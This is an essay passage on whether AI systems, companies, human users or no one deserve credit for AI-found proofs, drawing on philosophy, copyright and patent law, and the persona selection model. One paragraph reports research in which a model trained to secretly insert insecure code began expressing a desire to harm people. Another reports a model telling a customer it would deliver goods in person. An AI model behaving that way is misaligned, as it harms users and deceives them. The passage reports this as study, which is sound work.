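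Another explanation is that a sole byline suggests that one person did everything. To see which explanation is better, suppose the student had been running a program that checks millions of cases, and that this was half the work. The researcher could describe the program in the paper and sign alone without it feeling strange, so the amount of work done by a machine cannot be what bothers us. The difference seems to be that ChatGPT's emails responded to the researcher's ideas as a colleague would, perhaps by pointing out a gap in one step and suggesting another, and we are used to naming colleagues. But a sceptic will say that ChatGPT only produced the sort of text that a colleague would write. We cannot settle this from Fortnow's story, because the researcher had only the text to go on.

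We do not judge authorship between humans by the text alone, either. If one pupil works out a proof and another copies it, they may hand in the same page, but their teacher cares how each pupil produced it.

Within days, people were disputing how Astra had reached its results. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, though the proof presented it as new. The key step in the result on groups combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge was stunned by the result at first, but found it less novel once he engaged with it as he would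 if a human had written it.

Fournier-Facio applied the parity test, and it lowered his opinion of the work. It did not disqualify the system, since many good papers by people combine two earlier ideas. András Juhász of Oxford points out, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), that people also borrow without knowing it. A mathematician may hear an idea in conversation, forget the conversation and later "independently" rediscover the idea. Juhász compares this to a language model that has the conversation in its training data. But if parity held completely, someone should have accused Astra of plagiarism, and Miller accused OpenAI instead.

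The comparison with a human also requires a single AI worker. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. It is hard to say what the human equivalent would be. A very large department might be closer than one person, but papers don't list departments as authors.

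### Whether AI systems believe and act

The sceptic replied to Fortnow's story that ChatGPT only produces the text a colleague would write. Many philosophers would answer that having a belief or a goal is just a matter of behaving in the right way, with the right kind of organisation behind the behaviour. This view, called functionalism, defines mental states by what they do, whatever the system is made of.

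*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies standard definitions. A belief is a representation of how things are. A desire is a representation of a state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states. An intentional agent is anything that pursues goals based on its beliefs and desires. Suppose an AI agent working on a proof records that a lemma fails for even numbers and therefore stops trying to use it. The record then functions as a belief does in a person, and the instruction to prove the theorem functions as a desire.

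*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that, under most theories of belief, language agents can have beliefs. They can if having a belief means being disposed to behave and reason in certain ways. They also qualify under the stricter theory of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that a belief is an inner representation that guides behaviour because of its content. The main exception is psychofunctionalism, which bases its account of belief on the scientific study of how human minds are organised. A psychofunctionalist may say that a language agent is built too differently from us to believe anything.

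The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further, holding that ChatGPT can know, believe, want and wonder. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans". They start from things everyone says about chatbots, such as that ChatGPT answered a question, rather than from functionalism, and argue that we should take such remarks literally. Answering a question normally involves knowing something, knowing it involves believing it, and answering on purpose involves wanting to. We ascribe these states to people together, and Cappelen and Dever think we should do the same for ChatGPT unless someone gives us a good reason not to. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

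Language models are inconsistent, which is one reason not to regard them as authors. A model may tell one user that a conjecture is true and another that it is false, so it is hard to say which it believes. *Can AI systems have free will?* treats whether a system has beliefs as a largely empirical question, because a system has beliefs to the extent that its states are stable. That seems right, and it means that the answer could differ between a chatbot and an agent that keeps notes for weeks.

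A second objection is about meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice held that to mean something is to intend one's listener to believe it, partly because they recognise that intention. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees with Cappelen and Dever that theories like this were built with humans in mind, but objects that Cappelen and Dever do not explain where Grice went wrong. Until somebody does, the idea that ChatGPT means what it says is promising but lacks a theory to support it.

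Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, being an agent is not enough to be an author. A laboratory technician has beliefs and goals and may do excellent work on an experiment without being an author of the paper. But Cappelen and Dever's thesis does remove an objection. Harris's falling blocks could not be authors because they did not intend to be, but an agent told to write a paper might have that intention, in whatever sense it has intentions.

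Taking ordinary talk literally also produces too many authors. People say that Claude proved a theorem, but they say just as readily that Anthropic proved it, or that the mathematician using Claude did. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how hard it can be to choose between them.

### Credit for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. It gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Independent checks soon confirmed the proof.

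The main evidence about who did what is the note that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. By Alpöge's account, he and Claude tried, at his direction, to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" version of the problem. He then guided them to the right analogous situation in the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

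He gives one example. Decades ago Stepanov found a way to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method uses a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each point being counted. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions, so if the zero at each point is repeated m times, there are at most d/m points. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but nobody knew what it would mean to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one group to another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

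In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Maier writes that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of using a chain. The note itself is more cautious. It says that ideas from the toy problem "led us to examine" such chains, and it credits Claude by name only with the length. The quoted passages don't identify who found the ideas in the toy problem, one of which Alpöge calls "new and shocking". His timeline of the work begins on 6 October with a result OpenAI announced, so a competitor's research may also have contributed.

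Alpöge's own contribution began long before October. In another part of the note, which Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re: Riemann*, he says that as a student he secretly planned to work on the problem decades later, and tried to learn every tool he might need. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasizes this contribution. He objects to people who say that AI solved the problem alone, and believes that current AI could not have done so. The note supports him on the first point but cannot support the second, because that would require knowing how Claude performs without a guide, and the unit distance proof shows that models sometimes need very little guidance. Marcus also says that, so far as he has heard, the proof introduces no new techniques, which seems to conflict with the note.

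If a human collaborator had suggested the √X and then finished the proof before Alpöge, everyone would call the two co-authors. The proof is a better case for giving an AI the same credit as a human than Fortnow's imaginary student, because Alpöge knew he was working with an AI and still wrote "Claude and I". However, he was describing his employer's product, and mathematicians often credit their collaborators generously.

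The usual reason for naming the human as author is weaker here than in most cases. Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude drafted a version in ordinary prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. Three days after the announcement, Maier wrote that nobody could explain the proof from end to end. Alpöge could vouch for it because Lean had checked it, and by then anyone else could do so for the same reason.

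There was no paper and therefore no byline, so people chose their own wording. Mowshowitz's title credits Claude and Alpöge jointly with proving the hypothesis, and names Claude first. Marcus's title credits Alpöge with solving it with Claude's help. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at Waterloo who ran his own checks, called it the "Alpöge/Claude proof" in the title of his page on the result (2026). He has since been writing a guide to the proof with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It is unclear why the standard he applied to Alpöge would not also give these systems shared credit for the guide, unless credit depends on who had the main ideas.

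### Publicity and responsibility

A company that credits its model with a famous proof is also advertising the model. One commenter on *Authorship in the AI Age* called OpenAI's refusal to list people on the unit distance paper "purely deceptive marketing" ahead of a stock-market listing. The Riemann announcement came a day after Anthropic's listing. Maier reports that Alpöge mentions the timing in his note and calls the cynical interpretation false. Marcus found that the stock had hardly moved in after-hours trading, so if the announcement was meant to raise the share price, it had little effect.

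The names of human authors have commercial value too. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Alpöge on research closely related to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. According to Axios, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster also questioned whether OpenAI had taken up a line of research after learning about it from him and Alpöge, and whether private material from Codex had played a role. Proofs and Prompts notes that OpenAI has denied that the pair's conversations were in the model's training data.

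A company's interest in a claim matters here because outsiders depend on the company to tell them what the model did, though that interest does not make the claim false. OpenAI first announced that its ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reports that the company corrected this after mathematicians pointed to the recent papers. Fournier-Facio thinks that the company's mathematicians did their best to credit earlier work, and blames "the big PR machine". On the programmer Simon Willison's (2026) reading, OpenAI said that a solution had cost less than $2,000 in computing, but not how many problems it had spent that much on without finding one. Without that number, it is difficult to say how much of the success is Astra's and how much belongs to whoever picked out the ten problems that worked.

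OpenAI replied to its critics that it takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and meets the standards "generally expected of human mathematicians". But nobody had said the proofs were wrong, and the company had already released Lean versions that anyone could check. Miller and Fournier-Facio had complained that other people were not credited, which Lean does not check. OpenAI said it would make small updates to the paper that week.

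## The view that the ideas belong to no one, and what the law does

No person has claimed to have found the ten results that OpenAI published in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI has not called its system their author. Perhaps the results have no author. People who hold the third view think a proof can be like the regular ripples that wind makes in sand, which nobody designed, even though a proof consists of sentences that seem to come from someone.

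### Knowledge without a knower

In a 1967 lecture, "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", the philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that knowledge can exist without anyone having it. He distinguished three "worlds": physical objects (world 1), mental states and experiences (world 2), and the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments (world 3). In *Three Worlds* (1978), he used the example of *Hamlet*. A copy of the play is a physical object in world 1, but the play itself is the same in every edition and belongs to world 3.

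Popper distinguishes subjective knowledge, which is a state of somebody's mind, from objective knowledge, which is the content of a theory, roughly the part that a good translation preserves. He argues that this content is more than an aspect of anyone's thinking, because a theory has consequences that nobody has thought of. Einstein worked out special relativity in 1905 and found only afterwards that it implies E = mc², though the equation had been part of the theory's content from the start.

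The 1967 lecture applies this to logarithm tables, which people once used to multiply large numbers by hand. Popper supposes that a computer calculates and prints a set of tables to fifty decimal places. Libraries receive the volumes but find them too cumbersome, and nobody ever looks at most of the figures. Each figure still represents a mathematical fact, so Popper counts it as objective knowledge even if no one ever knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* calls this knowledge "without a knowing subject".

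The unit distance proof may have been in the same position until Sellke and Sawhney checked it. Popper would say that the knowledge was already in the file. But he counts conjectures and theories as objective knowledge whether or not they are true, and gives Newton's theory of gravitation as an example, so a model's failed proofs would qualify as well as its successful ones.

Popper did set one condition for a book to belong to world 3, which is that somebody could in principle understand it, even if nobody ever does. The unit distance proof easily meets this condition, since nine mathematicians understood it well enough to shorten it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is so long that whether it meets the condition depends on how much time and help a possible reader may have.

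Ulf Persson, a mathematician at Chalmers University in Sweden, pointed out in a 2012 review of Popper's *Objective Knowledge* that if an unread book counts as knowledge because someone could read it, a library of every possible combination of letters would already contain all knowledge. The unit distance proof would be on a shelf there, among countless near-copies with a mistake in one line. Nobody could find it, so the achievement lies in picking it out. OpenAI's model did that, but we can't tell from Popper's three worlds whether anyone deserves the credit.

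Popper also did not say that objective knowledge has no author. He describes world 3 as the products of the human mind, and he says that Einstein worked out special relativity. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he compares human knowledge to honey, which bees make, store and eat without keeping to what each has made. Bees made all of the honey, even though nobody asks which bee a spoonful belongs to. Even the logarithm tables depend on people. Popper grants in *Three Worlds* that computers can work out the consequences of a theory, provided that people have built them and given them programs "which we have thought out".

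This probably does not cover a language model. Someone who programs a computer to print logarithms knows the method and could calculate any one of the figures by hand. OpenAI's developers designed a training procedure, but as far as anyone has said, none of them worked out the route from Erdős's grid to number fields of growing degree. Popper assumed that a person had supplied the method for whatever a machine found. Without that assumption, his example supports the third view more strongly than he intended.

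*Knowledge as Code* (2026) applies Popper's scheme to language models. It defines a knowledge medium as a material form in which knowledge exists outside any single mind, and from which a knower can recover it. The media it lists are oral tradition, written text, computer code and the weights of language models. On this account, prompting a model is like asking for a book at a library desk. The comparison is fair when someone asks for the date of a battle and the answer was in the training data. It is less convincing for the unit distance proof, which nobody had written down, because the model had to combine the necessary ideas even if the weights already held them.

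Popper's logarithm tables suggest that we cannot infer from the proof whether a conscious mind produced it. The figures are the same whether a mathematician or a machine calculated them. In a passage quoted in the Society for the Philosophy of Information's *Classic Text in PI Epistemology without a Knowing Subject* (2013), Popper says that studying world 3 can throw "an immense amount of light" on the world of subjective consciousness, but we cannot learn from the figures whether any consciousness was involved in producing them.

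### The author as a role

Literary theorists also questioned the need for authors. *Creating with AI* traces much of the current debate to two essays, Roland Barthes's "The Death of the Author" (1967) and Michel Foucault's "What Is an Author?" (1969).

Barthes argued that a text is a fabric of quotations, in a language its writer did not invent, and that readers should stop looking for its meaning in the writer's life and intentions. He was writing about human authors, including Balzac, though his description nearly fits a language model's output too. If being made of other people's words means a text has no author, then no text has one, and the third view applies to human writing as much as to AI output.

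Foucault argued that an author's name groups certain texts together, affects how seriously people take them and identifies someone to punish if the texts are dangerous. He called this the author function and pointed out that it changes over time. In the Middle Ages, by his account, readers accepted a scientific text as true only if it carried an author's name, while stories circulated without one. Later, stories came to need an author's name and scientific texts no longer did. He could imagine a culture in which "discourse would circulate without any need for an author".

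One of his examples is a mathematical treatise. In the preface, "I" means the person who wrote it, at a particular time and place. In the middle of a proof, the "I" in "I conclude" could be anyone, because anyone who accepts the same axioms can take the same step. A proof by a language model certainly has this second kind of "I", and the dispute is about whether the model has anything that corresponds to the "I" of the preface.

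*AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (Bjerre, 2026) takes up Foucault's idea after a quarrel on Danish television. The culture minister had told an entrepreneur who used AI while writing his autobiography that he had not written it himself. Bjerre replies that no writer is the sole origin of a text, and that the author is the person who can answer for it. This is close to the publishers' view, though he reaches it from the opposite direction. His definition works well for an autobiography, because the entrepreneur can say whether the book is true to his life, but less well for a proof that its human sponsor cannot explain.

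Uebel and Hamamra (2026), in *Authorship After Generative AI*, draw on both essays to argue that "AI authorship" is a category mistake. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced that term with the example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. The visitor has misunderstood what sort of thing a university is. Uebel and Hamamra think people make a similar mistake when they assume that whatever produces a text is its author. They argue that an author must be accountable, vulnerable and able to justify the work in dialogue with others, and that a statistical system cannot meet these conditions. They add that creativity has always depended on archives, infrastructure and other people's labour, which the idea of the solitary author conceals.

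If they are right, saying that Claude wrote a proof is confused, not just false. But their conditions seem to be ones a system could meet or fail to meet. Models can already answer objections to a proof, and institutions could change who counts as accountable. Vulnerability is a stronger condition, since a model seems to lose nothing when its proof fails. Even so, the claim that present systems have nothing to lose could be true now and false later, unlike the claim that the university is one more building, which could never become true.

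Uebel and Hamamra want identifiable people to remain answerable, as stewards, for works made with AI, and they do not conclude that such works have no author. Kunwar (2026), in *Authenticity and Authorship Beyond the Algorithm*, reaches a similar position using Hannah Arendt's distinction between labour, work and action. A language model can do the labour of producing sentences and support the making of a work, but it cannot take a position in public and be accountable for it. Both arguments lower the author's status but keep a human in charge, so they leave a text without an author only if nobody takes on that role.

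In November 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written the whole of an act that the 35-member city council had adopted. His prompt was 49 words long. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) argues that such a text can be law even though ChatGPT had no intention of making law, because law does not need an intention behind it. The council's vote gave the act its force, regardless of who drafted it. Mathematicians have no equivalent procedure, because voting to accept a paper does not make its theorem anyone's discovery.

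### Authorship gaps

The philosopher Tamer Nawar uses the term "authorship gaps" for works that have the marks of authorship but no author. When readers call an essay perceptive or careless, they are normally praising or blaming whoever wrote it. If a language model produced the essay, there may be nobody to praise or blame, although the essay is just as good or bad.

In *Artifacts Without Authors*, Irmak (2024) argues more generally that generative AI has given us artifacts that have no author. Philosophers often define artifacts as intentional products of human activity, which suggests that every artifact has an author. A picture from an image generator is a plausible counterexample. Somebody asked for a picture and engineers built the system to make pictures, so it is not an accident like a stain that resembles a face. But the person who asked may have had no idea what the picture would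 look like, and the engineers did not know that anyone would ask for it.

One reply is that such a work has a great many authors, each with a small share. Hundreds of masons may have worked on a cathedral over two centuries, and we still say that they built it. The shares are harder to trace with a language model. A user who discloses using AI may still be passing on an argument that some unknown person published first, but that person contributed even if no one can identify them. Uebel and Hamamra's picture of distributed creativity fits this reply better than it fits the idea of a gap in authorship.

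On this reply, earlier mathematicians, Chen and OpenAI's staff would share the credit for the unit distance proof, but none of them combined the parts into a counterexample. Combining the parts is what mathematicians usually mean by finding a proof, and they would credit a person for it even if every part were old.

The reply therefore accounts for the idea's ingredients but not for the rest of it, which belongs either to the system or to no one. Establishing an authorship gap requires showing that no person had the idea and giving a reason to deny that the system had it. Neither Popper's worlds nor Foucault's author function provides such a reason.

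### Copyright

When somebody wants to own the remainder, courts cannot leave it unassigned for long. For mathematics, copyright law avoids most of the problem because it protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. The US Copyright Act excludes any "idea", "concept", "principle" or "discovery", and the TRIPS agreement, which covers members of the World Trade Organization, excludes "mathematical concepts as such". Nobody owns copyright in the unit distance theorem, and nobody would even if Erdős had proved it himself. Anyone may restate the proof in new words, as the nine mathematicians did. Miller's complaint that Astra's proof presented his argument as new concerns scholarly credit, which copyright does not protect.

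The law treats the wording of a paper, or a picture, differently from an idea. The leading American case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler built the Creativity Machine, which generated a picture titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He applied to register the copyright, listing the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused because it registers only works by human authors, and a district court agreed.

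An appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025. Writing for the court, Millett (2025) used other provisions of the Copyright Act of 1976 to decide whether a machine can be an author under the Act. Copyright belongs first to the author, so an author must be able to own property. It usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and the author's widow or children can inherit certain rights. These rules make little sense for a machine, and Millett concluded that the Act is best read as "making humanity a necessary condition for authorship" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2025).

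None of this depends on whether the machine was creative. Millett mentions Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and says that Congress and the Copyright Office can deal with such machines when they arrive. She also explains how a company can be an author. When an employee makes something as part of the job, the Act treats the employer as the author, but a human must still have made it.

Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had made and used the machine. The court did not consider this argument, since he had not properly raised it with the Copyright Office. CLL's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* calls this the crucial question the court left open. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* expects the human authorship rule to have little practical effect, because an applicant can name the person who used the AI. But naming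 the user may not be enough, since the Copyright Office said in a January 2025 report that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the result. Still, naming the machine, which Thaler sincerely believed to be the author, was certain to fail.

He then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a work can have copyright "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026). On 2 March 2026 the Court declined to hear the case. It gave no reasons (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The appeals court's decision stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it and could take up the question in a later case.

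Under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work with no human author "shall be taken to be" the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating it. *Examining the Challenges of Intellectual Property in AI-Generated Productions* (Mazhar, Zare and Veysi, 2025) notes that this person could be the programmer or the user. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games*, a case about a video game of pool, the High Court treated the game's designer as the author rather than the player, although the player's moves partly determined each image on the screen. It is not obvious how this would apply to someone who gives a chatbot detailed instructions for an essay.

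Under the Act, a court must treat somebody as the author of a work that has no human author. That person gets copyright for 50 years but no right to have their name on the work. Parliament thus recognised something like an authorship gap more than thirty years before ChatGPT, and assigned the property without claiming that anyone had created the work. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the British government asked whether to abolish the rule.

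Mazhar and colleagues describe arguments for giving ownership to the developer, who paid for the system, to the user, who may have put real skill into the prompts, or to nobody, so that everyone can use the output. These arguments are about incentives and fairness. A picture like Thaler's could be free for anyone to copy in the United States but belong to somebody in Britain, even though it was made in the same way, so neither country's rule settles whose idea it was.

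### Patents and the inventor's mind

Patents come closer to protecting ideas because they protect inventions, although they don't cover mathematical formulas as such. Under American patent law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. Courts define conception as the formation, in the inventor's mind, of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Someone who only builds or tests the invention on another person's instructions is not an inventor.

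Conception does not require knowing that the invention works. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), researchers at a drug company had the idea of treating HIV with AZT, and government scientists then showed that AZT was active against the virus in human cells. The appeals court held that the company's researchers were the inventors on most of the disputed patents, because they had the complete idea before they learned the results. A model that produced a correct design by luck, and could not tell it from its bad ones, would fail this test, but not because it didn't know the design worked.

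Thaler also filed patent applications around the world naming a second system, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing emergency light. The British, European and American patent offices refused them because an inventor must be human, as Mazhar and colleagues recount. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but it does not examine applications for novelty or inventiveness first. An Australian judge also ruled for Thaler that year, but a higher court overturned the decision in 2022. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously in December 2023 and rejected his argument that he owned whatever DABUS invented because he owned DABUS.

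Thaler partly succeeded in Germany. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2024 that a patent application must name a human inventor, but it accepted one that named Thaler and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. Many mathematicians have reached a similar compromise, putting a human name on the byline and a statement about AI elsewhere in the paper.

In the American case, *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the appeals court relied on the Patent Act's definition of an inventor as an "individual", which it held means a human being. It did not apply the conception test, and said it did not need to ponder "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention. JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection* notes that the Supreme Court declined to review this decision too. How much a person must contribute to an invention made with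 AI remained open.

The US Patent and Trademark Office has changed its guidance on that point. In February 2024 it told examiners to ask whether a person had contributed significantly to the invention, using a test that courts had developed for joint inventors. It withdrew this guidance in November 2025, saying that the test does not apply between a person and an AI system because the system is not a person. The office now compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. It accepts that they may "generate ideas", but it treats the human who conceived the invention as the inventor.

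This is difficult to apply when the AI system has produced the whole design. Suppose a chemist asks an agent for a better battery material and receives a complete recipe. After reading it, the chemist has a definite and permanent idea of the invention. But if a colleague had supplied the same recipe, the chemist would not be the inventor, because the colleague would have conceived the invention first. If the office treats the agent like the colleague, the material has no inventor and no one can patent it. If it treats the agent like a microscope, reading the recipe might count as conceiving the invention. The second option fits the comparison with laboratory equipment, but the agent, unlike a microscope, produced the whole design.

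Although the definition of conception mentions the inventor's mind, in practice courts look for outward signs and don't ask what it was like to have the idea. An inventor's own testimony about having had an idea is not enough without supporting evidence, such as dated notebooks, drawings or a colleague who heard the inventor explain it. The inventor must have been able to describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to make it.

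Under the doctrine of conception, a person who makes something new by accident and does not recognise it as new has not conceived it. A judge would look for recognition in what the person did next, such as setting the sample aside and running more tests. An AI agent in a laboratory can do these things too, which counts against a sceptic's claim that a machine never recognises anything.

The word "individual" in the Patent Act excludes DABUS because DABUS is not human, whether or not it has an inner perspective. In a similar copyright case, a macaque called Naruto took photographs of himself with an unattended camera, and an American appeals court held in 2018 that the Copyright Act does not allow animals to sue. Most people would grant that the world appears in some way to a macaque, but what Naruto had experienced made no difference to the ruling. An ape that invented a new tool would presumably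 also be excluded under *Thaler v. Vidal*. If Congress removed the word "individual" from the Patent Act, the courts would have to decide what they mean by a mind, and an AI system can produce the kinds of notebooks and drawings they now accept as evidence.

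## The view that the ideas belong to a character

Even if a court accepted an AI agent's dated notes as evidence that a mind had conceived an invention, it would have to decide whose mind. The "I" in the notes could refer to a neural network, one run of that network, or the persona it writes as. People who hold the fourth view think it refers to the persona. They think "Claude" and "ChatGPT" are names of characters, and that an idea in a conversation with Claude is Claude's in much the way that a deduction is Sherlock Holmes's.

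### Role-play and make-believe

The view began as advice on how to talk about chatbots without mistaking them for people. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and two colleagues proposed treating a chatbot's words as the lines of a character the model is playing. We can then say that the character "knows" or "thinks" something, as theatregoers do of Hamlet, without claiming that the network literally does.

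In their account, the model doesn't settle on one character at the start. Many characters fit the first few lines of a conversation, and fewer fit as it goes on. They illustrate this with twenty questions, a game in which one player picks an object and answers questions about it. A model may generate a statement that it has picked an object, but if the user regenerates the final answer, the new answer may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. So a character may seem to have had an idea for some time when the idea first arose in the sentence that expresses it.

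Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and argues that what chatbots produce is literally meaningless. Standard theories of meaning require a speaker to have the right causal links to the things the words refer to, an intention to communicate, or the ability to follow a convention, which includes being able to break it. Mallory thinks that the chatbots of 2023 met none of these conditions. He argues that their users are playing a game of make-believe, in which the chatbot is a character and its output is meaningful, rather than being deluded.

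He takes the idea from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who imagined cracks in a rock that happen to spell a story about three bears. We could enjoy the story even though nobody wrote it. Make-believe can also teach us about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is. Similarly, people can learn from the digital assistant Siri that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou while only imagining that someone has told them.

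A mathematician could learn in the same way that Erdős was wrong. But then "the model discovered a counterexample" is true only within the game, as "Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true only within the stories. Outside the game, the idea belongs to people or to no one, so Mallory has explained why we talk as if a character had the idea but has not shown that the character has it. Fisher accepts a similar result for responsibility in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*. He holds that AI agents are accountable only according to a useful fiction, and that developers should make clear to users that the agent is a fictional individual.

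Mallory limits his theory to the chatbots that existed when he wrote and allows that later systems might have intentions. Anyone who accepts a functionalist account of intention could say that the agents of 2026 already have them.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, turns the role-play account into a testable theory. It claims that a network trained to predict human writing learns to simulate the people and characters in it. In the paper's example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue this story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. The paper also claims that later training selects and refines one such character, called the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with this character.

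Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from training that had unexpected effects. After researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. This effect disappeared when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. They explain that a programmer who secretly inserts flaws is probably malicious, while one who inserts them on request is just following instructions, so the two kinds of training select different characters. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on text stating that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told that it was Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

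Marks and colleagues also report that Claude, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors", and that a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. These slips show that the model draws on human writing, but they are weaker evidence that it is simulating someone, because a system that only copied phrases might produce them too.

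Models' internal activity also provides evidence for this view. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lu and colleagues had three open models answer questions as 275 different characters, including a librarian, a ghost and a demon, and recorded the average internal activity for each. In all three models, the characters differed most in how closely they resembled a helpful assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, this dimension of difference exists before a model is trained as an assistant, which suggests that the training selects a character more than it builds one.

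One experiment is harder to reconcile with this view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was tossing a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. Although the model was completing the user's words and not the Assistant's, it continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The version of the network without assistant training gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances in most variants of the experiment. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected what the model wrote for the user.

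Marks and colleagues set out a range of interpretations of their theory. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature with its own goals and the Assistant is a mask it wears, so a proof by Claude would belong to the network. At the other, the network is like an operating system or the laws of physics and only the simulated character has goals, so Claude would be the only possible thinker. Marks and colleagues do not know which is closer to the truth, so people who accept their theory can still disagree about whose ideas these are.

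### Characters who know more than their authors

When Holmes first meets Watson, he works out from Watson's tan and stiff arm that Watson has been in Afghanistan. Arthur Conan Doyle had already decided this and chose the clues to fit. Holmes may seem the quicker thinker because Conan Doyle could spend a week on a reply that Holmes gives at once, but Holmes never solves anything that Conan Doyle could not. A novelist can write that a character has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but cannot write out the proof without having one.

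The main difficulty with comparing Claude to Holmes is that no person had worked out the proof of the Riemann hypothesis beforehand, yet the proof exists and a computer has checked it. If Claude is a character in the way that Holmes is, it is unclear who worked out the proof for Claude, as Conan Doyle worked out Holmes's deductions.

One reply is that the network was. Marks and colleagues often compare the network to an author and use the comparison to explain mistakes. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known better. Marks and colleagues think an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because the network cannot count them. On their account, the character supplies the intentions, and the network limits what the character can do. Finding a proof depends mostly on ability, so by the same reasoning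 the credit should go to the network. But this gives up the fourth view for the second, on which the idea belongs to the AI system and "Claude" is just the name it writes under.

Whether an idea belongs to the character also depends on where in the process it appeared. OpenAI's model arrived at number fields in its chain of thought. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether models treat a chain of thought as what the Assistant is thinking or as preparation for what the Assistant will say. If it is preparation, the character received the idea ready-made, much as Holmes received his.

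The other reply is that Claude is not fictional. The forum post *are llms persisting interlocutors* argues that Frodo, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, cannot respond to a reader, whereas a language model responds to what the user writes. It calls language models virtual entities and compares them to a shopping cart on Amazon's website, an example borrowed from the philosopher David Chalmers. The shopping cart runs on many machines around the world and isn't a physical cart, but it is a real part of how people buy things.

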